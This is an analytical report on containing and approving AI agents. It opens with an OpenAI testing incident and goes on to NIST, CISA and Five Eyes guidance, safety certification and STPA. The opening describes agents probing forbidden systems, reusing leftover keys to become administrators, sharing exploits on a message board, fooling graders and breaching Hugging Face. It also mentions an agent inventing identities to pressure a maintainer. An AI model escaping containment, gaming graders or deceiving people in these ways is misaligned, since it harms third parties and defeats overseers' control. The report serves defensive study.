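Incident responders normally remove the intruder before restoring the service. In July, OpenAI cleaned and rebuilt Artifactory, but then restarted tests in which agents, the intruders in this case, again looked for a way out. The agents that set up the second message board ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the forbidden internet access were available. Rebuilding the server did not change anything that model had learned during that training.

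Agents also built on work from runs that had ended. On July 19, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Shutting down a sandbox normally disposes of its contents, but this material was stored outside the sandbox, where later agents could find it.

Stopping the models also took time. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20, and by July 23 staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had been shut down. They later found another version and shut it down on July 29.

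No human attacker was directing the agents, which were trying to pass a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems that were off limits, and that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. Investigators don't usually look for motives like these. When an alert led back to an authorised hacking test, it presumably looked like a sign that the test was working as intended, which may be why the on-call staff let the test run.

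The intrusion also harmed a company that had no part in the test. OpenAI had designed its network controls to prevent unauthorised connections, block prohibited destinations and track what each model did online. It now warns other organisations not to assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. TechRadar's August opinion piece *When the attacker has no human left to catch* describes the intrusion as crossing cybersecurity's "most feared threshold".

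But NIST had already raised the possibility, in an earlier request for comments, that a model could breach security without any attacker, by pursuing the wrong objective or by meeting its goal literally but in an unintended way. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the responses and reports that most respondents still wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one.

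Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes a case from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. Network separation offers little protection against this if the agent is allowed any way to message people.

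The OpenAI incident is weak evidence that isolation fails as a principle, because the agents were never properly isolated. It is much stronger evidence that organisations should treat their own agents as possible intruders that persist and cooperate. Incident response probably needs the most rethinking, since it is unclear what it means to eradicate an intruder that the organisation plans to run again.

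### What OpenAI changed

Most of OpenAI's infrastructure changes apply old security advice more strictly, but its changes to how it monitors and trains models have no real counterpart in the older frameworks.

| Change | Which reading it fits |
|---|---|
| Outbound connections only to approved destinations | Old advice |
| Virtual machines for high-risk code, with two separate layers of network isolation | Old advice about independent safeguards |
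| Isolating, restricting or replacing shared services | Old advice |
| Using its own models to keep testing the defences | An old practice, at a pace meant to match the agents |
| Pausing a run unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false | Old advice, with the default reversed |
| Monitoring the reasoning that models write as they work | New threat |
| Training models to stay within bounds, with set thresholds for stepping in during training | New threat |
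| A response plan for misaligned behaviour that says who may halt a run | Both |

The 30-minute rule most directly addresses the June 27 failure, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, somebody would need a reason to let a run continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

Monitoring written reasoning is possible only because the contained program writes readably about what it is about to do. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, since the models wrote very openly about their attempts to fool automatic graders. But people at OpenAI had already seen the message board in May and again in June, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

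Changing the model's behaviour is the biggest departure from established practice, which treats the model as untrusted and puts the safeguards outside it. OpenAI has some evidence that behaviour matters. When it gave models the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This measure takes little effort, but it still leaves some risk when a company runs hundreds of tasks many times and one agent can share its discovery with the rest.

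### The US guidance on rogue agents

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI", and their definition of an agent would cover quite ordinary ones. The press used the plainer term "rogue AI agents", as in Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

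The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system. A near-miss falls short of an incident but poses a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. By these definitions, OpenAI arguably had a control incident on May 26, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

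Prompt injection does not count, because the agent is then following an attacker's instructions. That distinction could be hard to apply to messages on a message board. OpenAI says messages from other agents helped draw its models away from their tasks, and it is debatable whether a note from another misbehaving agent counts as an instruction from an "adversarial source".

The ten practices fall into five stages:

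- Prepare: put technical safeguards in place, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors themselves.
- Respond: collect and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

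Several of the detailed recommendations apply directly to the summer's events. The agencies want operators to use infrastructure once and discard it, to confine communication between agents to intended channels, and to send any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway. They say operators should also expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and should have a way to terminate the agents quickly. The recovery practice applies directly to OpenAI's decision to resume on July 7.

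The guidance mostly supports the view that old frameworks can be adapted. Nine of its ten technical recommendations cite existing NIST guidance. The exception is the advice to tell agents clearly what the task covers and what is out of bounds, which is close to what OpenAI found so effective. But the citations can make the old frameworks look slightly more applicable than they are. For example, the agencies file the advice to watch for channels through which an agent could copy its own model under general headings for risk assessment and network protection, which were probably not written with that threat in mind.

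*Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin from November, lists further work for the agency, including updating its main incident response guide and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". But the playbook does include a practice on coordinating with affected parties, and the agencies also want operators to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Hugging Face had found OpenAI's hostname in its own investigation, so such a channel might have connected the two companies before July 20.

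The objection is still reasonable, because the agencies wrote mainly for the organisation running the agents. A victim benefits only if that organisation notices the problem and chooses to follow voluntary advice, and OpenAI did not notice the problem until after Hugging Face had made it public. Stronger identity checks on agents would not have helped Hugging Face work out whom to call either, since the agents used other people's credentials.

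Potential victims have other official advice, including the NSA's guide. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA issued its own defensive guidance in December. Faster containment would have mattered to Hugging Face, where the agents spread in less than a day. But it puts the work on the victim, who did not start the agents and cannot switch them off.

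## Approval in advance: security authorisation and safety certification

When OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, it was in effect approving a repaired system, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Most organisations make this kind of judgement before they first switch a system on. For example, a senior official authorises a payroll system, or an independent assessor certifies a braking system. Whoever approves a system needs assurance, which is evidence that justifies confidence that the system meets its security or safety requirements.

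NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US government's main catalogue of safeguards, treats the strength of a safeguard separately from assurance, which is the confidence that it works as intended. A lock can be strong and still give its buyer little assurance if nobody has tested it.

Security authorisation and safety certification come from different professions, but both assume that somebody can describe the system, that an assessor can examine the system described, and that the organisation then runs the system the assessor examined. Agents make these assumptions harder to meet because the description leaves out most of their tasks, they may behave differently in a test than at work, and they can pick up new notes, tools and skills the day after approval.

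### From catalogue to signature

Security staff usually call the NIST catalogue SP 800-53. It sorts its safeguards, which it calls "controls", into 20 families such as access control, audit and incident response. A US federal agency uses it roughly like this:

1. Staff rate the harm that a breach of the system could do as low, moderate or high.
2. They take the baseline for that rating, which is a ready-made set of safeguards, and adjust it to suit the system.
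3. They put the safeguards in place, and an assessor checks whether each one works.
4. A senior official reads the results, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs an authorisation to operate.
5. Staff monitor the system and report significant changes, which may send it back for another assessment.

Because of the last step, approval has always involved more than a one-off decision. For years, NIST has also allowed "ongoing authorisation", in which the official relies on a steady flow of monitoring results instead of reapproving the system on a fixed date.

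NIST adapts the catalogue to new technology through overlays. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers select safeguards from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST started its overlay project for AI, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in August 2025. It renamed the project COSIS on October 20, 2026, because an executive order of September 29 had directed federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

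NIST's project web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed overlays: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST has finished none of them. Only the predictive AI overlay has any text on the page, an annotated outline from January 2026. Neither of the two agent overlays had appeared when NIST last updated the page, on October 20.

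NIST's schedule has slipped from its first aim of issuing a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST moved the first drafts to between April and June 2026. It put agents in the last of five volumes and planned final versions of all five for 2027, if resources allow. Organisations that deploy agents today have to adapt the catalogue themselves.

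NIST's method may also leave a gap. The team takes a published list of attacks on AI systems and finds the safeguards that counter each one. This works against outsiders who poison training data or steal a model. But nobody attacked OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face, so an overlay's writers might well miss that case if they work from a list of attacks.

### Three safeguards applied to an agent

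The outline covers two workflows, predicting when machines will need repair and screening job applicants, but its draft text is still a fair guide to how the catalogue would extend to agents.

| Safeguard | What carries over to an agent | What has no referent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A separate identity with minimal permissions | Fixed functions from which to work out the minimum |
| Baseline configuration | Approved versions of the model, standing instructions and tools | An approved version of what the agent has learned since |
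| Event logging | Records of logins, tool calls and changes to permissions | An event that corresponds to a decision |

NIST explicitly applies least privilege to AI agents as well as people, and it suggests giving each part of an AI system its own identity. OpenAI's package service would have benefited from this advice. But NIST's outline tells organisations to set minimum permissions according to the system's "assigned functions", and an agent that takes whatever task comes next has none, unlike a program that screens job applicants.

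A baseline configuration is a record of a system's approved state, which staff compare with the running system. NIST's draft extends the record to machine learning libraries, data pipelines and model settings. A baseline for an agent would also include its standing instructions and the description of each tool, which would be tedious but not difficult to add.

The agent's memory is more of a problem. If the baseline includes it, every note the agent writes is a departure from the approved state, but if the baseline leaves it out, the official has approved only part of what determines the agent's behaviour. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, describes an agent whose software saved skills that the model had written for itself. The agent found a channel around the restrictions on its task, used it even though its instructions forbade this, and saved the method as a reusable skill,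 which was improved in later rounds. A baseline that listed only the model and the tools would have shown no change.

NIST's draft also warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. It advises organisations to rescan for vulnerabilities after "significant" changes to the model or its data pipeline. That advice is hard to follow, because if small changes can have large effects, staff often can't tell which changes are significant until they have tested them.

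The outline lists event logging only as a candidate, with no draft text. Recording an agent's actions is easy because the runtime can log each tool call. In a payroll system, "clerk raised salary" records both the event and the decision, and an investigator can ask the clerk about it. An agent's log shows that it sent a payment, but no event marks when one of forty emails led it to do so. Storing everything the model read and wrote helps, but staff then have to work out which part mattered.

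Another candidate on NIST's list is "predictable behavior", which requires a system to respond to invalid input in a documented way. On a web form, letters in a date field are invalid. An agent accepts any text, and an injected instruction is usually good English, so it is hard to say what counts as invalid input.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The clearest official argument for keeping the old frameworks is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written with security agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. The agencies maintain that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to handle agents within established cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

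They sort the risks into five classes and describe what each looks like in practice:

- Privilege: a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration: a customer support system checks permissions only when it starts, so an attacker can exploit an approval that is out of date.
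- Behaviour: an agent with the goal of keeping a system running disables security updates, because updates require a restart.
- Structure: a planning flaw makes connected agents hand vague subtasks back and forth until the system strains. Some then invent results, which other agents accept as true.
- Accountability: several agents handle a payment together, something goes wrong, and their scattered logs don't show which component caused it.

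Any security team would have recognised the first two classes ten years ago, along with nearly everything in the appendix. The appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it deploys agents, such as short-lived credentials, encryption and practised incident plans. The behaviour class is newer, and the agencies recommend measures for it that have no close counterpart in older guidance, such as comparing an agent's stated intentions with its actions and testing whether it can evade its monitors.

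The agencies also concede that existing tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partially capture real conditions. They conclude that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible" where such gaps remain, and add that some models may behave differently during a test. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to rely on established frameworks, because those frameworks depend on an assessment. If the assessor can't validate the agent, the official who signs the authorisation has very little evidence on which to base the decision.

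To limit the harm agents can do, the agencies tell organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to widen their access gradually, and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards and testing methods mature. Reversibility can make up for some of the missing assurance. A company needs less confidence in an agent that moves files to a recycle bin than in one that erases them. Reversibility helps much less when an agent sends email or reads secrets, because nobody can undo either action.

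The guidance relies on existing practice for almost all its safeguards, but not for judging whether an agent is safe enough to run. It also conflicts with what organisations are doing. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work, which is not low-risk.

### What safety engineers certify

Safety engineers worry about harm that needs no attacker. Three of their standards show what a certificate usually rests on.

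IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers work out how much the system has to reduce the risk and assign the system a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. At level 3, a system that operates continuously must average less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Engineers can calculate this for hardware from the failure rates of the parts. Software does not wear out, so instead of estimating a failure rate for it, they have to use stricter development methods at higher levels.

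Stricter methods are little help with a language model, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line and there is no specification to check it against. One could try to measure a failure rate directly. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 5 per cent gives

λ ≈ 3 / *T*

After *T* hours without a dangerous failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*T*. To show fewer than one failure in ten million hours, the tester needs 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. Running in parallel, 10,000 copies of an agent could accumulate those hours in about four months.

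The amount of testing is therefore not the main obstacle. The result holds only for the same model, the same tools and a similar mix of tasks, so testing must start again with each new model. An attacker does not choose tasks at random, and agents that share discoveries, as OpenAI's did, do not fail independently. The tester also has to recognise a dangerous failure. For the valve system, that is a failure to shut the valve, but nobody could list every dangerous failure of an agent with access to a company's computers.

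ISO 26262 covers electronics in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver could avoid it, which is called controllability. Unless the hazard is harmless, it gets the best controllability rating if at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, and the worst if fewer than 90 per cent could. The three ratings combine into a level from A to D, where D requires the most care. A life-threatening hazard in a common driving situation is level D if drivers can rarely prevent the harm, but level B if nearly all of them can.

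An agent that makes ten tool calls a second has no driver in this sense, because a person watching it can't react in time to prevent a particular call. If the action is reversible, though, someone who restores the files the next morning does part of the driver's job, and it would be reasonable to give credit for that.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for instance when a working camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and the car brakes hard. Of the three, it is the closest to what goes wrong with agents. Engineers first define the operating domain, which might be motorways in dry weather at up to 110 kilometres an hour. They then look for conditions within it that trigger dangerous behaviour, and test further for hazards they hadn't thought of.

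A scheduling agent could have an operating domain of one company's calendars, three tools and a few kinds of request, but an open-ended agent has none. This seems to be its most basic deficit, because the other two standards rely on something similar. A failure rate means little without knowing the conditions it was measured under, and engineers rate controllability for particular driving situations.

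### Analysing commands instead of failure rates

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that does not need failure rates. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it on the view that accidents come from inadequate control rather than from a chain of broken parts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how an analyst models a system as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which sends commands to whatever is below it and receives feedback. The analyst asks which commands could be unsafe in which circumstances and assumes the worst case instead of estimating how likely it is.

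*RL-STPA* (2026) sets out the method in five steps. For example, a mail-order company could apply them to an agent that has permission to delete records from its customer database. The agent removes duplicate records and those of customers who have asked to be forgotten.

1. Define the losses to prevent, and the hazards (states of the system that could lead to them). The company could lose a record it needs, or keep a customer's data after it should have gone. The hazards are a needed record that is missing with no copy to restore, and a record that remains past the legal deadline for erasing it.
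2. Draw the control structure. A data manager instructs the agent. The agent sends deletion commands to a gateway, which passes them to the database. The database returns search results and a count of deleted records, and the manager gets a daily summary.
3. Find the unsafe commands. STPA gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and the table below takes one example of each.
4. Work out why each might happen. The agent may have searched the database in the morning, before a customer placed an order at noon. Text in a customer's notes may contain an injected instruction. Or the database may report that it deleted nothing, because another program had locked the record, and the agent may respond by widening its search.
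5. Derive requirements that prevent the unsafe commands or limit the harm.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives it when it should not | It deletes one of two customers who share a name and address | The database hides a deleted record for 14 days before erasing it |
| The agent fails to give it | It overlooks a customer's request for erasure | Separate software shows the manager all overdue requests |
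| The timing or order is wrong | It deletes a duplicate before moving that record's unpaid orders to the one it keeps | The gateway refuses to delete a record with unpaid orders |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | It keeps deleting after the manager cancels the job | The gateway checks before each deletion that the job is still active |

None of the requirements depends on how often the agent makes the mistake, and most do not depend on the cause. For example, the gateway protects unpaid orders whether the agent was out of date, confused or following an attacker's instructions.

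The table also includes the overlooked erasure, which access rules miss. A reference monitor can block a bad request, but it can't make an agent send a request it has omitted. Because the analysis starts from two losses, it also reveals a conflict between them. A longer recovery period protects the company from mistaken deletions, but the hidden copy must still be deleted before the legal deadline.

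The method depends on a list of commands. If the agent also has a command line, it can remove records by running a script, restoring an old backup over the database or changing a retention setting. The only command left to analyse is then "run something", for which the four questions have no useful answer. The company could take the command line away. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that in STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, the best kind of intervention is a redesign that eliminates the hazard. That is an easy choice for the mail-order company, but a general coding agent would lose most of its usefulness without a command line.

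STPA also has no rule for when to stop the analysis. An analyst can always imagine another scenario, and the official who signs the authorisation must still decide, without a numerical estimate, whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### STPA on real designs

The Five Eyes agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for agents, along with a version for security and a related method for investigating incidents. They argue that risks in agent systems often come from how models, people, data and tools interact rather than from one faulty part. The published applications are promising but early.

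*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools: one lists events, one changes them and one sends email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then mentions the medical appointment in its email to the colleague, even though no attacker is involved and every tool works correctly.

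Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA by listing the people affected, what each of them values and what each could lose. The user values privacy, and the other attendees of a meeting value prompt news of changes. From this list they derive two rules that software can enforce. Emails must leave out information private to anyone other than the recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to an email to each attendee.

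Software outside the agent would sort actions into four groups: always blocked, required, allowed without asking the user, and referred to the user. The required group covers necessary commands that the agent fails to issue, a failure that access rules don't address.

The evidence so far comes from a formal model rather than a working system. The Alloy tool searched every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found cases in which private data reached an outside email. With them it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell people about it. The rule works only if someone has correctly labelled the appointment as private. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because precise safety requirements are hard to state for one with a wide scope.

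*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to do safety analysis. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards identified include a model call that nobody logs, two results that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved. The first two are problems of record-keeping and configuration, which suggests that STPA can help fill gaps in the catalogue's safeguards as well as replace failure rates.

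It is still unclear whether the method works for AI more generally. *RL-STPA* points out that the method's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for a controller that learned its behaviour. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness extends to AI systems. None of these studies compares agents built with STPA against agents built without it, so the support for the method is mainly its record in fields such as aviation and how sensible the resulting requirements look.

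### Approvals that lapse

One way to handle a system that keeps changing is to update its approval as it changes. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a risk management framework for agents, with continuous monitoring, tenth in importance among the field's needs but fourth in cost-effectiveness.

The fullest account of how this could work is by Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. A person or organisation sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Below the ceiling, the agent's current authority depends on evidence, and a piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

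Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

where *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test report can be genuine and recent, and so valid, but inapplicable because the tests used last month's model. When evidence stops counting, software works out which claims relied on it and reduces the agent's authority accordingly. New evidence can raise the authority again, up to the ceiling.

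A wide range of changes can trigger a reassessment:

- The agent changes, through a new model, prompt, tool, sub-agent, stored memory or learned skill.
- Its surroundings change, for instance when a safeguard fails or a service it depends on degrades.
- The organisation becomes less willing to accept risk.

Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests under assumptions about market volatility. When the market is severely disrupted, those assumptions no longer hold, even if the agent has not changed. The agent may then have to operate under smaller limits, ask for approval or only make recommendations.

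Each change in the agent's authority gets a new version number. Suppose the agent places an order under version 41 and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit, which creates version 42. The software that submits orders rejects this one because its version number is old. This prevents a problem that the Five Eyes agencies also describe, in which a system acts on an outdated approval.

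Shajari tested the design in simulated trading scenarios, where the software behaved as intended. This is decent evidence that the mechanism can work, but not that it would prevent harm in a real company. The mechanism also relies on someone recording in advance which evidence depends on which assumption. For example, if nobody recorded that the safety tests assumed an empty memory, the mechanism will not respond to a full one.

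The number of triggers for re-approval could also be a problem. Zabolotnii proposes that a reviewer's approval cover exact versions of the context, the rules, the component, the input and the output, and lapse if any of them changes before the agent acts. This strictness is useful because it stops an agent from getting approval for one payment and making another. But an agent whose context changes every few seconds would have to pause while the reviewer decides. For routine work, an organisation will want to allow some changes without a new approval. Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system that keeps learning needs no new assessment for changes that it planned and documented at the first one. The notes that an open-ended agent will write to itself are much harder to plan for.

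### Who may suspend an approval

Under SP 800-53, the official who signed the authorisation can withdraw it. Waiting for an official to act is too slow when an agent can do serious damage in an hour, so most proposals let software reduce the agent's authority at once and leave restoring it to people. The Five Eyes agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

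An agent's authority can be reduced without switching it off. Tallam lists six ways to interrupt an agent: pause it, refer the decision to a person, narrow its permissions, modify the action, defer the action until a condition is met, or roll back what the agent has done. His software makes each of these decisions in a few millionths of a second, but he has not yet tested the full design on a live agent benchmark.

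Zabolotnii is more specific about the people involved. His scheme specifies an accountable role, the reviewers' credentials, who has a veto, how quickly reviewers must respond and who is responsible for the safe fallback if they don't. A model may supply evidence but may never authorise a consequential action or change its own limits. If no qualified reviewer is available before the deadline, the action waits or stops, and is never approved by default.

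Someone needs to be responsible for the fallback because suspension is also a command, so STPA's table applies to it. When suspended, the trading agent may hold positions that somebody then has to manage, and the mail-order agent may have deleted only half of a customer's records. An attacker could also try to trigger a suspension deliberately to disable a competitor's agents.

The people with the power to suspend may also have reasons not to do so. A team that depends on an agent's work is badly placed to judge whether the agent should stop. The US bank supervisor's framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026) extends banks' existing rules for managing risky models to agents, and it includes internal audit and independent challenge. Regulated banks already have departments for this, but most companies that deploy agents probably don't.

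### What evidence would count

A common approach is to combine many signals into one trust score and let the agent act while the score is acceptable. The Five Eyes agencies recommend trust scoring, among other measures. Zabolotnii objects that a good result in one area can hide a failure in another. He cites an introductory example from one vendor's documentation, in which software quarantines a message if a weighted sum of three risks reaches 0.6. A message that was 85 per cent likely to be asking for someone's password scored only 0.38 and got through.

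His alternative is a set of gates. If any gate fails, or its result is unknown, the agent may not act. He compared the two rules on 174 invented cases in which a coding agent wants to change a file. With the weights and threshold from a published example, the score let through 56 of the 63 faults it should have blocked.

That comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the gates, because the choice of threshold matters more than whether there is a score. Zabolotnii also shows that a score gives the same results as the gates if its threshold is no higher than its smallest weight. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, any single warning blocks the action, as it would with the gates.

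A more worrying result came from 124 further cases, which another company's model wrote blind. The gates and the well-tuned score each let through 35 of 79 faults. The cases are synthetic, so this 44 per cent miss rate is little guide to any real deployment, but no rule for weighing evidence can react to a fault that nothing measures. Continuous assurance responds quickly to the changes it was set up to monitor, and critics object that agents behave in ways nobody anticipated.

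Some evidence lasts longer than other evidence. The mail-order company might hold four kinds when its agent changes.

| Evidence | After a new model | After a new tool | After new memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passed 1,000 test tasks | Out of date | Out of date for tasks that could use the tool | Doubtful |
| The gateway refused every deletion it should have refused | Mostly holds | Holds if the tool also goes through the gateway | Holds |
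| Staff restored deleted records in a drill | Mostly holds | Holds if the tool cannot reach the hidden copies | Holds |
| The agent worked for six months without an incident | Weak | Weak for anything the tool does | Fairly good if its notes build up slowly |

Evidence about barriers outside the model remains valid after most changes, while evidence about the model's behaviour has to be collected repeatedly. This is a strong practical argument for the systems-security approach of treating the model as untrusted. An official can still validate the gateway even if they can't validate the agent. This approach also fits the advice of NIST, NSA and CISA that operators should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume after an incident, which is a new approval based on the barrier.

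The entries are qualified with "mostly" because a better model may find a flaw that its predecessor missed, as OpenAI's agents did in the rebuilt package service. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* derives a requirement that safeguards match or exceed the model's actual capabilities "at all times". Nobody could certify that, because a model's full capabilities are not known in advance. The company can meet a weaker requirement: each time it changes the model, it can have the new one attack the gateway in a sealed copy of the system before giving it access to any customer records.

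## Human approval and the power to intervene

Before the mail-order company's agent deletes a batch of records, the gateway could ask a person. Most builders of agents fall back on this at some point, because a person may notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule about. How much protection it gives depends on what the person actually does. There are three main arrangements:

- The data manager approves each deletion before it happens. Engineers call this a human in the loop.
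- The agent deletes records as it goes, while the manager watches and can stop it. This is a human on the loop.
- The manager decides beforehand which records the agent may delete and how many a day, and reads a report afterwards. Some recent writers call this a human over the loop.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent can still have to ask before every step. Finer scales of autonomy may not help much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, piloted a survey question based on five roles, from operator to observer, and dropped it because developers found the options slow and difficult to interpret.

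### What an overseer needs

Jenkins and colleagues give four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the causal power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems.

Nadia's trip to Lisbon shows how easily an agent can undermine human approval and the power to intervene. Suppose that, before the £540 goes to the attacker's account, Nadia gets a message asking her to approve it. It matters a good deal whether the page with the false account details was read by her employer's agent A or by agent B on another company's servers.

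| Condition | A read the page, six tool calls earlier | B read the page, at another company |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | She can refuse, and no money has left yet | She can refuse only if B has to wait for her answer |
| Access to the facts | The page is in her employer's log, but the message shows only the flight and the price | The log belongs to B's company |
| Authority to act | It is her trip, so she can cancel it | She can cancel her booking but cannot order B's company to halt its agent |
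| Procedures | Her employer can require a check whenever account details change | The two companies must have agreed on a procedure beforehand |

In the first case, only access to the facts is clearly missing, and stating in the approval message that the account is new could provide it. In the second case, all four conditions are in doubt, and redesigning the message would not be enough because most of the remedies belong in a contract between the companies.

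Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the test run on June 27, but they did not know what the agents' messages meant. The power to intervene may also not work in practice. *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), an INFORMS opinion column, warns of kill switches that nobody has tried under realistic conditions. Jenkins and colleagues write that an agent may describe its work so confidently that the supervisor trusts it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

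### A thousand approvals

If an agent takes *n* actions, a share *q* of them need approval, and each decision takes *t* seconds, the reviewer needs

*n* × *q* × *t*

seconds. With 1,000 actions, approval for all of them and 30 seconds a decision, that is 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours and 20 minutes. An agent that makes ten tool calls a second could have done the same work in under two minutes. Somebody who reviews every action properly has swapped their job for a worse one.

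The obvious solution is to reduce *q*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. If a reviewer saw only those, 1,000 actions would produce eight requests, which would take four minutes to review. This estimate is rough because about half of the calls came from software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo. It also depends on software correctly identifying the eight irreversible actions.

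Human involvement currently appears to fall as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's data, humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex. The drop is understandable because complex tasks have more steps to approve, but a safety engineer would want human involvement to increase with complexity.

### How people use the approve button

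Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve almost every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93 per cent of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent in August. Many users also avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 43 per cent of active command-line users had set rules that in practice let the agent run almost any command.

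A 97 per cent approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless. When the agent presents a plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, so they are evidently willing to say no when they have something substantial to read.

As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to move from approving its actions to monitoring them. Anthropic's February study found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, which is reasonable but incomplete.

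The interruptions are weaker evidence that users would stop something dangerous, because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

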